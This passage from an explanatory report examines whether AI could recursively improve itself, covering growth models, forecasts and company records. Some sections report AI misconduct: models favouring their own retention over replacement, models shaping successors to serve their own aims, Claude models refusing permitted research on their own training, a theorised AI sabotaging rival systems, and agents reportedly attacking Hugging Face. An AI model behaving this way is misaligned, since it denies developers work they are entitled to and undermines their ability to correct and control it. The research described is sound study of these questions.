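Estimates by Tadepalli and by Cunningham and colleagues both put the loop near the threshold. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both divide the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort and draw on some of the same studies. An error in those studies would affect both results.

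### What could hold the loop back

The elasticities can also fall as AI improves, because bottlenecks weaken the loop.

Human judgment is one thing that might limit the speed-up. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers at AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Fifteen of them distinguished coming up with ideas from carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought that AI could generate plenty of ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad. A METR experiment described by Cunningham and colleagues is consistent with these views. Agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model found cheap improvements at first, but spending more than a few thousand dollars on a run brought little further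 gain. Spending on human researchers kept bringing gains for longer.

Eleven of the 25 researchers named computing power as a possible limit, since AI agents need chips to test their ideas. Whether this limit matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. A researcher with more time can design an experiment more carefully, or run a small one and extrapolate from it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers over the period, and Whitfill and Wu looked at how strongly the companies responded by buying more chips per researcher. They used this response to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which is high when one input can easily replace the other and zero when the two are useful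 only in fixed proportions.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing at 2.58, which means that each can easily replace the other. But the largest models were also growing, and a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the model it is meant to improve. When they counted experiments of that size instead of raw computing, the estimate fell to about zero.

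Suppose AI gives a company 100 times as much research labour but no more chips, and that labour and computing start out equally important. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 2.58, research effort rises about 35-fold. If it is zero, research effort doesn't rise at all. Whitfill and Wu show that in the second case AI could set off an explosion only if progress would have exploded anyway with a fixed number of human researchers, which they find fairly implausible.

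Their data are not enough to show which version is right. They had 27 observations, and they assumed that every company always spent a third as much computing on research as on training, because a press report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the result, but a change in the ratio over time would. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could give teams random amounts of labour and computing and compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff or twice the chips.

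Five of the researchers named data as a limit. Better algorithms don't help much if a model has nothing new to learn from. Part of what counts as algorithmic progress may also come from better data, and some of those gains, such as those from filtering low-quality text out of the training set, are available only once. AI can help with other kinds of data, for example by building practice tasks for later stages of training. However, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, which would make data a less serious limit.

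**Larger training runs.** Some algorithms pay off only in big runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that algorithmic efficiency grew faster for the largest training runs than for small ones, at 2.5-fold a year compared with 1.5-fold. An extreme version of this is

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

where T is training computing. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Improving the algorithms until A is 100 leaves it at 100, because the run is too small to use them. Capability rises to 10,000 only when T reaches 100 as well. An AI that improved algorithms on a fixed set of chips would soon stop making better models.

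But companies may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that get more out of small runs, as university laboratories already do. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that rapid self-improvement may still be possible with fixed computing power, but only if research shifts toward such algorithms.

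AI may also help with only some of the algorithms. If two necessary steps of a training run each use half the computing, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient, the whole run becomes only about twice as efficient, and improving that step further gains almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues think brief spurts of growth like this are likely, starting where results are easy to check.

### Better at improving AI, but not at other work

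Improving an algorithm is unusual work because a computer can quickly check whether the new version is faster. AI might therefore become superhuman at it without becoming much better at managing a project or negotiating a contract. Cunningham and colleagues model this by separating narrow capability, which helps find better algorithms, from broad capability, which is useful in the rest of the economy. In their model, only narrow capability feeds back into the search for better algorithms, so algorithmic efficiency can accelerate while broad capability does not.

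Whether broad capability accelerates too depends on how the benefit it gets from better algorithms changes over time. Suppose the total elasticity for the narrow loop is 1.2, so algorithmic efficiency accelerates, but each 1 per cent rise in efficiency reduces the benefit to broad capability by 0.3 per cent. Broad capability then behaves as if its total elasticity were 0.9, and its growth slows. A lack of good training data for ordinary work could produce this pattern.

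If the acceleration is narrow, engineers who write and tune AI software would lose tasks first, while those whose work is harder to check would see slower change. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than broad acceleration. It could still broaden, because an AI that is only good at optimising algorithms might discover a method that lets models learn from far fewer examples, which would help with everything else.

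### Loops through the economy

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed supply of chips. In reality, a more capable model earns more money, which pays for more chips, which help to produce a more capable model. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) developed a general theory of networks of such feedback loops in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* They list how strongly each part of the network speeds up every other part, then calculate a single number for the amplification of the whole network. Growth accelerates if that number is above 1, even when no single loop is strong enough to accelerate it alone.

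Cunningham and colleagues, including Halperin, apply the theory to AI. They combine the feedback loop through algorithms with two loops through revenue. In one, revenue pays for data and larger training runs. In the other, it pays for more experiments and more agents, which find better algorithms. For progress to speed up, the strengths of the three loops must add up to more than 1. With a research response of 9 per cent, the loop through algorithms contributes about 0.6, so the two revenue loops would have to contribute more than about 0.4.

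AI could also speed up its own improvement by raising the revenue that pays for research and data centres, but nobody knows whether it does. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said that AI had not changed their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years, but the revenue of leading AI companies has been tripling each year. This loop may therefore be much stronger for an AI company than for the economy as a whole, although these companies pay for most of their research with investors' money. It is also slower than the loop in which AI improves algorithms, because a company can't build a data centre as quickly as it can change its code. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

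In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) finds a similar effect between companies. Suppose two AI companies each have an internal loop of strength 0.7, and each gains 0.4 from the other's improvements through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs. The combined strength is 1.1, so progress across the industry sustains itself, although neither company's would alone.

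### Faster progress at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published an assessment of AI research at Anthropic, based on 11 weeks of access to internal data. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of its four authors, had also worked on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (listed in the references of The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*). Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing used for training was not the cause. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

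This does not show that the loop sustains itself, because a growing company also adds staff and computing. A one-time doubling of research speed, after which progress continued at the new pace, would look the same. Burtsev argues that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop. A loop that has just passed the threshold may look like ordinary growth at first, because each improvement has to wait for the next model before it can help. If the loop multiplies a gain by 1.5 in each generation and a generation takes six months, the gain can grow at most 2.25-fold a year, however many agents the company runs.

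Employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated in October that it made them about 12 times as productive. That is almost exactly the uplift needed to meet the threshold over the 16 index points in the September calculation (e raised to the power 16 ÷ 6.5 is 11.7). But the newer models presumably score higher than Claude Opus 4.8, so they would need a larger uplift to meet the threshold, and METR regarded these quick polls as very weak evidence.

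METR saw no evidence that a shortage of computing power, data or algorithmic ideas would stop further progress within 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

### What forecasters expect

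Some forecasters expected less acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted AI would speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting many kinds of events) estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029. They measured progress by the growth rate of effective computing, which combines the size of training runs with algorithmic efficiency. The median estimate was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters. The Anthropic data cover only one company and use a different measure, but they suggest that progress there was already almost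 twice as fast a little over a year after the study.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted a different event in *Automating AI Research* in May 2026. Clark put the chance that a leading model would be able to train its own successor without human involvement at about 60 per cent by the end of 2028, and 30 per cent by the end of 2027. These figures imply a chance of about 43 per cent that it happens in 2028 if it has not happened before then. Clark's main reason is that AI mostly advances through routine engineering, such as scaling up systems and fixing what breaks, and that AI can already do most of this. The later date allows for the possibility that research also needs creative ideas, of which Clark saw few signs in AI at the time. If it has not happened by the end of 2028, Clark would conclude that the current approach to AI has a fundamental deficiency.

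Ege Erdil is more sceptical about the timing. Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2025 that AI as generally capable as people was about three decades away. In a debate Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil has also said, in a conversation Epoch AI published, that some earlier predictions about mathematics and AI companies' revenue were too conservative. Patel has also moved towards earlier dates, and in November 2026 predicted AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

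| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in METR's pilot | August 2025 | Growth in effective computing triples by 2029 | 8% |
| Experts in METR's pilot | August 2025 | Growth in effective computing triples by 2029 | 20% |
| Clark | May 2026 | A leading model can train its successor alone by the end of 2028 | 60% |
| Erdil | November 2026 | An explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 | 20% |

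Someone could consistently give 60 per cent to Clark's event and 20 per cent to Erdil's, because full automation need not bring an explosion.

Forecasts are useful because forecasters must commit to a number and a date that anyone can check later. They can also account for factors the growth models leave out, such as whether governments will intervene. But they can't measure the strength of the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. Most forecasters rely on the same benchmarks and company reports, so agreement among them adds little independent evidence, and there is no past intelligence explosion to test their skill on.

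Forecasts also seem to depend on where the forecaster works. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often thought it would take conceptual breakthroughs. Only two of the 25 interviewees clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Interviewees offered competing explanations for the difference between the two groups. Company researchers have watched earlier objections turn out to be wrong, and their managers encourage them to discuss the subject. Academic culture rewards scepticism, and some academics fear for their funding or reputation if they take an intelligence explosion seriously. But people who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join AI companies, which have a financial reason to exaggerate.

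The sample can't show how common either view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and ten of the 25 who took part came through personal networks, including an AI safety training programme. The interviews took place more than a year before METR's assessment, which gives some support to the company researchers' claim to have better information. In the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic estimated its own acceleration at 1.7-fold. According to Infobae, METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz notes that, based on public models alone, one could still argue that the pace had hardly changed. An academic who relied on published results could therefore be wrong despite having good reasons for scepticism.

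## Arguments about whether an AI would choose to build a successor

The growth models assume that AI systems will work on their successors whenever a company wants them to, and whether a company wants this depends on the costs and returns covered so far. An AI acting for its own ends might instead build a successor that nobody had asked for, refuse to build one that its company wanted, or accept the job and design the successor to serve its own aims.

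Researchers disagree about whether current systems have aims of their own. The arguments require only that a system act as if it had aims, so readers can take words such as "want" and "fear" as metaphors.

### Omohundro's argument for self-improvement

Good argued that a sufficiently capable machine could design a better one. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave a reason why it would. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, described several "drives", meaning tendencies that advanced AI systems will have unless their designers counteract them. One of these is a drive to self-improve. The argument, which Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) illustrates with a chess-playing robot, goes as follows:

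1. The robot has a goal, winning chess games, and chooses the actions that it expects to serve that goal best.
2. Once the robot is capable enough, those actions include changing its own software or hardware.
3. A better algorithm helps in every later game, so a single change can be worth more than a great many good moves.
4. The same reasoning works for almost any other goal, so systems with very different goals all have a reason to improve themselves.

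Omohundro doubted that barriers to self-modification would work. If designers stopped a robot from editing its own code, it could build another program, a successor, to do the forbidden computation.

The argument assumes that the system pursues its goals consistently. Omohundro defends this assumption by pointing out that inconsistency wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever without being better off. A system that examined itself would try to remove such flaws. But a system has to be fairly consistent already to try to avoid waste, and a language model that answers the same question differently when it is reworded may not be consistent enough.

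Another assumption is that the system can tell how a change will affect its goals. Omohundro warned that a change which subtly altered them could make the system act badly, by its present standards, for its entire future, and therefore expected systems to study themselves and write down their goals clearly before changing anything. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) shows that the ability to modify itself is harmless to an idealised agent if and only if the agent foresees the effects of the change and judges them by its current goals.

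### Salib's objection

If the agent can't foresee the effects, the same reasoning can favour leaving itself alone. The law professor Peter Salib makes this case in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He starts from the usual reasons people fear advanced AI. A very capable system can have almost any goal, it will probably seek resources and resist shutdown whatever its goal is, and nobody knows how to ensure that its goal is the intended one. He argues that all of this applies equally to an AI considering whether to build a more capable AI. Gans had reached a similar conclusion with formal models, but Salib considers two of the models' assumptions contestable, including that the AI could not solve this control problem.

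Salib argues that it is harder than it seems for an AI to pass its own goal on to a successor. In his example, a factory AI was rewarded in training for making paper clips. If its successor is rewarded only for the paper clips it makes itself, the two AIs compete for the same metal. Sharing a single reward doesn't solve the problem, because a system may learn to value something that merely accompanied the reward in training. The first AI may have come to value bending metal, while the successor may discover that casting is faster and come to value that. The successor would make more paper clips, but the first AI would regard it as a failure.

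Salib cites an experiment in which an AI made this kind of mistake. Researchers rewarded it for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were always scarce. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

How much this should deter an AI depends on the size of the risk and the gain. Suppose an AI has 1,000 days to pursue a goal, and improving itself takes the first 100. The table uses these invented numbers to show how high the risk of a change in goals can be before improving stops being the better choice on average.

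| Speed after improvement | Days' worth of work if the goals survive | Acceptable risk if the changed system ignores the old goal | Acceptable risk if it works equally hard against the old goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 1,080 | 7% | 4% |
| 2 times | 1,800 | 44% | 22% |
| 10 times | 9,000 | 89% | 44% |

So a risk of changed goals is not enough to support Salib's conclusion. An AI that cared only about the average outcome would accept a large risk for a large improvement, although larger improvements probably make changed goals more likely.

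Salib's case is stronger if the AI can wait. Suppose the tenfold improvement carries a 50 per cent risk, and another 200 days of checking would cut this to 10 per cent. Improving at once gives 4,500 days' worth of work on average (900 × 10 × 0.5), and waiting gives 6,300 (700 × 10 × 0.9). Salib predicts that an AI would pause, declining to improve itself until it had learned to control the result, so progress would level off at roughly human ability, at least if AIs had any say.

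This prediction depends on the order in which abilities arrive. Salib expects AI to understand the danger first, then become able to improve itself, and only later learn to control what it builds. That order matches how hard these things are for people, since most can follow the argument for AI risk, few can improve the best AI systems, and nobody has solved the control problem. But AI abilities have not arrived in the order that people find natural, and an AI that can explain a danger may not act on it. Progress at Anthropic has sped up rather than levelled off, but that doesn't refute Salib, because the company, not the AI, decides whether to build the next model.

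### Checks, small steps and rivals

**Checking the successor.** Salib accepts that an AI that could verify its successor's goals would have nothing to fear. The disagreement is about whether an AI could do this more easily than people can. It might be more patient and run more tests, but direct access to its own parameters would not help much, since its goals are spread across billions of them in a form nobody can yet read. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, suggests that an AI might get around this by working out how to make a much more comprehensible AI that can understand itself.

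Some improvements need hardly any checking. If an AI rewrites the code that runs it so that the same calculations take half the time, its outputs and goals stay the same. Salib concedes that running faster is a relatively low-risk kind of self-improvement, but argues that a mind running at very high speed might come to want different things. That seems a weak reason to refuse a modest speed-up. Salib's objection therefore has little force against the gains in work per chip that matter so much in Tadepalli's simulations, but much more against training a new, more capable model.

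**Small steps.** An AI could also edit itself a little at a time and test each version before going on, but small risks add up. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of preserving the AI's goals, the chance that they survive 100 steps is about 37 per cent. If each step has a 99.9 per cent chance, the chance over 100 steps is about 90 per cent. Salib adds that a system whose goals had drifted would not want to restore the old ones, because it would judge the drift by its new goals.

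An unchanged copy of the original could compare every version with itself and keep the power to undo a change. At first, this would keep drift from going unnoticed. But eventually the original would have to judge a system much more capable than itself, which is the problem that small steps were supposed to avoid.

If someone else will build a more capable AI anyway, an AI that refuses to build one gives up the benefit without removing the danger. Salib thinks AIs could escape such a race among themselves more easily than people can, because they might show one another their code or reason that an exact copy will make the same choice, and because there would be few of them at first. But one capable system that didn't care about preserving its goals would be enough to restart the race.

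An AI's nearest rival is the company that runs it. Leading companies replace their models within months, so a model that refused to help build its successor would lose any influence over it without preventing it. If the model wanted to preserve its goals, it would do better to take part and try to shape the result. Salib also considers AIs that stop people from building better systems by corrupting their data or adding bugs to their code. An AI that could do this would already be a serious danger, even if it never improved itself. Salib's argument is therefore strongest for an AI that can decide whether a successor exists, and weak for one that can only influence what the successor is like.

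### Trusting a successor's reasoning

An AI that was sure of its successor's goals would still have to trust the successor's reasoning. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to the problem of an employer with a much more intelligent employee. The first AI decides exactly what the successor is like, but the successor will face situations that the first AI can't understand. The first AI can't check in advance every decision the successor will make, so it has to trust the method that produces those decisions.

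Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a strict version of this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A property "tiles" if each generation has reason to pass it on to the next. An AI that acts only after proving that an action is safe might want to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same proof system. To approve the successor, the AI has to reason that any action the successor proves safe will be safe, which requires the general principle that whatever the system proves is true.

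A consistent system of this kind can't prove that principle about itself. Under the principle, if the system proves that 1 = 2, then 1 = 2. Since 1 is not 2, a system that proved the principle could also prove that it never proves 1 = 2, and so prove its own consistency. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can do this. Martin Löb proved a stronger result in 1955, that such a system can prove "if this system can prove the statement, the statement is true" only for statements it can already prove.

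The first AI could still approve a successor with a weaker system of proof, because a stronger system can sometimes be used to prove that a weaker one is sound. But each generation could then prove less than the one before. A successor with an equally strong system might still be safe, but an AI that insists on this kind of proof could not get it for that successor.

Logicians have tried several ways around the obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that approving a single conclusion is easier than approving everything a successor might conclude. The first AI could therefore let the successor prove theorems but not act, which is safe but makes the successor an assistant instead of a replacement. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief run into the obstacle, and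 offers two that avoid it. *Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) finds that basic tiling seems to work if the AI proves that safety proofs will exist, instead of trying to prove safety directly.

A more radical answer is to use probabilities instead of proof. Such an AI needs only to expect that its successor will do well, so Löb's theorem does not apply. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent of this kind never strictly prefers modifying itself to trusting its own later decisions.

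The results depend heavily on their assumptions. One is that an agent's rewards depend on what it does, not on its reasoning. Another is that the agent's choices in different situations fit together. Choices can fail to fit together if, for example, an agent has to press a red or green button twice and forgets its first choice in between. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and a mixture pays nothing. If the agent expects to press red the other time, it presses red this time too and gets $5. Demski and colleagues assume that such cases don't occur, and they call the resulting belief in one's own good decisions "bold and unjustifiable". They present the results as sketches, and these cover an agent that leaves itself unchanged, which is easier to justify than building something more intelligent.

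Current language models do not wait for proofs before they act, so Löb's theorem won't stop them from building successors. According to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), it is still unclear how requirements such as preserving goals hold up when systems based on these models revise themselves many times. Demski's work has since moved closer to what happens at AI companies. *Abram Demski*, a page from the research training programme MATS, describes a model for studying when one learning reasoner should trust another, where one represents human progress and the other AI progress.

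### Experiments with current models

Several experiments from 2026 asked models about their own replacement or gave them a say in it, but only in hypothetical or simulated situations. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models 1,000 scenarios in which a company could replace its AI system with one that scored slightly better. Each model answered every scenario twice, once as the current system and once as the proposed replacement. They counted how often a model favoured keeping the old system when answering as that system but favoured installing the new one when answering as the replacement, although the scores were the same both times.

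Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40 per cent of scenarios. The rate ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4 Fast. Some of this may be role-playing, since a model told it is the current system may argue for that side as a lawyer would. A low rate doesn't necessarily show good judgment. In a further test with real model names and scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any challenger, including some with lower scores.

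Models resisted less when the replacement seemed to be a continuation of themselves. Telling a reasoning version of Qwen3 that the new model was the old one with some further training (fine-tuning) cut its rate of resistance from 33 to 17 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by its own successor, Gemini 3 Pro, 89 per cent of the time, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27 per cent. Salib's argument implies some resistance to being replaced, but it gives no reason for a model to trust a successor more because it comes from the same company.

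A model that builds its successor might also make it more like itself. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open-weight models on short dialogues about what "I" refers to. Some versions learned that they were their weights, and others that they were their goals, preferences or whole family of models. The dialogues contained no wishes or intentions. Hao and Ho then told each model that it had developed a more capable successor and asked it how to set up the successor.

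In 96 per cent of cases, the original models chose a successor that follows its human operator. Versions that identified with their goals, preferences or model family did so in only 41 to 46 per cent of cases, and about as often trained the successor as a continuation of themselves. Versions that identified with their weights, which a new model would not share, still chose a successor that follows the operator in 85 per cent of cases. A model's motives to shape its successor may therefore depend on what training has taught it about itself, and not only on the general logic of pursuing a goal.

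The options offered also affected the answers. When Hao and Ho asked the original models only whether the successor should keep their preferences or get different ones, about 98 per cent of answers kept them. The models made forced choices in a single message, so the results show only what they say they would do. Hao and Ho also trained each version only once. Models' training data includes many stories about this situation, so their answers may repeat a familiar plot. For example, a test question in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) asks a model whether its successor should serve the developers' goals or its own. The question was inspired by a passage of *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which one AI must work out how to align the next one to itself.

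*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to real engineering work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, placed models in simulated jobs as research assistants at a leading AI company. Two Claude models often refused research that would reduce models' autonomy or contribute to their own training. They may have wanted to protect their goals, but the refusals could equally have come from training that makes models cautious about sensitive work. Either way, the company could reword the task, retrain the model or give the job to another one.

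## Records from AI companies: how much of the next model AI already builds

AI companies already use their models to build the next ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all published figures on this in 2026. Most of them are measures of how much work AI does, which is easier to measure than how much sooner the next model arrives as a result.

### Code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. Before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code that never reach the shared codebase.

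The number of lines of code that each engineer merged per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code as well as suggest it. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

The two figures are slightly odd together, because if an engineer merges eight lines for every line in 2024 and Claude writes 80 per cent of them, the remaining 1.6 lines are more than the engineer merged in total before. Anthropic explains that its tracing system misses some of the code Claude writes, and that the remainder includes lines that other software generated automatically. Claude's true share is therefore probably well above 80 per cent. One employee Anthropic quotes had not written any code for about five months.

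AI can write a high share of the code without greatly increasing how much engineers get done. Suppose an engineer spends 40 per cent of the week writing code, and an agent takes over 80 per cent of that without needing any of the engineer's time. This frees 32 per cent of the week, so the engineer gets about 1.5 times as much done (1 ÷ 0.68). The gain is smaller if the engineer has to read everything the agent writes. Anthropic reports that code review has become a new bottleneck.

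The eightfold figure also overstates the gain, as Anthropic acknowledges. An agent may use more lines than a person would for the same job, and staff give Claude work they would otherwise have left undone. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic says this work wouldn't have happened without AI, so it was presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's pay.

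Many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not all staff agreed.

Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) assumes that, with eight times as much code, the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones, and concludes that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

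A simple formula, which is not Kwa's own, shows why the answer is so much lower than eight:

research output = code^(1/3) × other work^(2/3)

The formula assumes that code accounts for a third of what goes into research, so eight times as much code, with the same amount of other work, doubles research output. If half of the new lines are padding, there is only four times as much useful code, and output rises 1.6-fold. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the quality of the lines, which nobody outside Anthropic can inspect.

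### How much faster people work

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude extra jobs like the 800 fixes.

Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and developers have overestimated their gains from AI before.

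Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers one interpretation of a fourfold gain. If the gain were real, Anthropic should be willing to give up all its AI assistance in exchange for its technical staff being able to do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings, thinking and writing. Redwood Research considers a gain of that size very unlikely.

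In its November 2026 update, OpenAI reports asking its own researchers a similar question about what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its computing. If a team of ten would get as much done with six people and agents as with ten people and no agents, each of the six does the work of about 1.7 people. If agents made each person four times as productive, the team should be willing to give up 75 per cent of its headcount.

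This answer is probably more reliable than a multiple given on its own, because respondents have to weigh the agents against something else they want. But it may be too low, because a team that loses four members also loses what they know, and researchers may not like trading away colleagues. The two companies also use different models, so OpenAI's answers don't refute Anthropic's.

Estimates for Anthropic alone range from less than twofold to twelvefold:

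| What the estimate measures | Date | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | April to June 2026 | 8 |
| Median staff estimate of own output, compared with no AI | March 2026 | 4 |
| Staff estimate of own output with Claude Mythos 5 | Mid-2026 | about 6 |
| Staff estimate of own output with the best internal model | October 2026 | about 12 |
| Researcher productivity implied by the growth in code | July 2026 | more than 2 |
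| Speed of AI research, in the company's own judgment | August 2026 | less than 2 |
| Growth of benchmark scores, compared with before October 2025 | October 2026 | 1.9 |

The August judgment comes from a risk report Anthropic published that month. Benzinga (2026) writes that the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models. METR checked the relevant part of the report against internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

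The staff estimates roughly tripled between March and October, while benchmark scores rose about twice as fast as before. Both can be true because a company's pace can rise less than its staff's output. Under the same cost estimate, a fourfold uplift for staff gives a 1.6-fold rise in research effort, and a twelvefold uplift gives only about a 2.3-fold rise. Improvements also take months to reach a finished model, so the scores available in October partly reflect the smaller uplift in the spring.

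According to Infobae, METR thought the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in harder-to-check work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster.

METR's account of how Anthropic's researchers work is more relevant to who designs the successor than the multiple is. The researchers told METR that AI advances research mainly by assisting people, not by making contributions on its own. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarized METR's findings similarly in a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that AI alone can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model. METR did see some signs that fully autonomous contributions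 would soon play a larger role.

### What OpenAI's agents do all day

OpenAI reports that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August 2026. Before June, its agents had run for less total time than its people worked.

eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this figure counts the hours that agents ran, including agents started by other agents, and divides them into eight-hour days. OpenAI therefore ran about 25 hours of agents for every eight hours that a person worked, which is not the same as having three extra researchers for every human one. An hour of running time could produce a week's worth of good code or nothing usable. A few heavy users probably also raise the average a lot, since in August a researcher at the 90th percentile spent more than 11 times as much on agents as the median researcher. By October, median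 spending had quadrupled to $2,400 a day at list prices.

OpenAI's active experimenters also ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025. The number rose along with the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but the company also had many more chips by then, so some of the increase would probably have happened without agents.

OpenAI sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. In January, code for research and infrastructure dominated. By August that category had grown, and so had technical help and the monitoring of training runs. High-level planning was still a minimal share.

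That last finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI measured output in tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Deciding to give one experiment the chips may take a sentence, while the code for it takes thousands of lines, so planning would be a small share of the tokens even if agents did all of it. OpenAI provides better evidence by stating that people still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. In the summer, they paused some training of OpenAI's latest models after its agents had launched a cyberattack on the company Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026).

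Some of the engineers' work has already changed. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them so that it could improve its systems instead. Researchers also post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that those questions have moved to. Engineers whose job was to answer such questions now do different work, but there is no sign in these records that the company needs fewer engineers overall.

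The agents' success rate depends on the length of the task. OpenAI used another AI agent to judge the outcome of researchers' requests and to estimate how long each would have taken a person.

| Human time the task would take | Completed without help, March 2026 | Completed without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success depends on the kind of task as much as on its length. Working alone, they succeeded at 79 per cent of requests to monitor a training run, 35 per cent of requests to launch one, and 25 per cent of requests to write code for inference and serving, the systems that run finished models for users. An engineer who steps in only at the end would therefore review, on average, about four attempts at inference and serving code for each one that works, compared with about 1.3 for monitoring a run.

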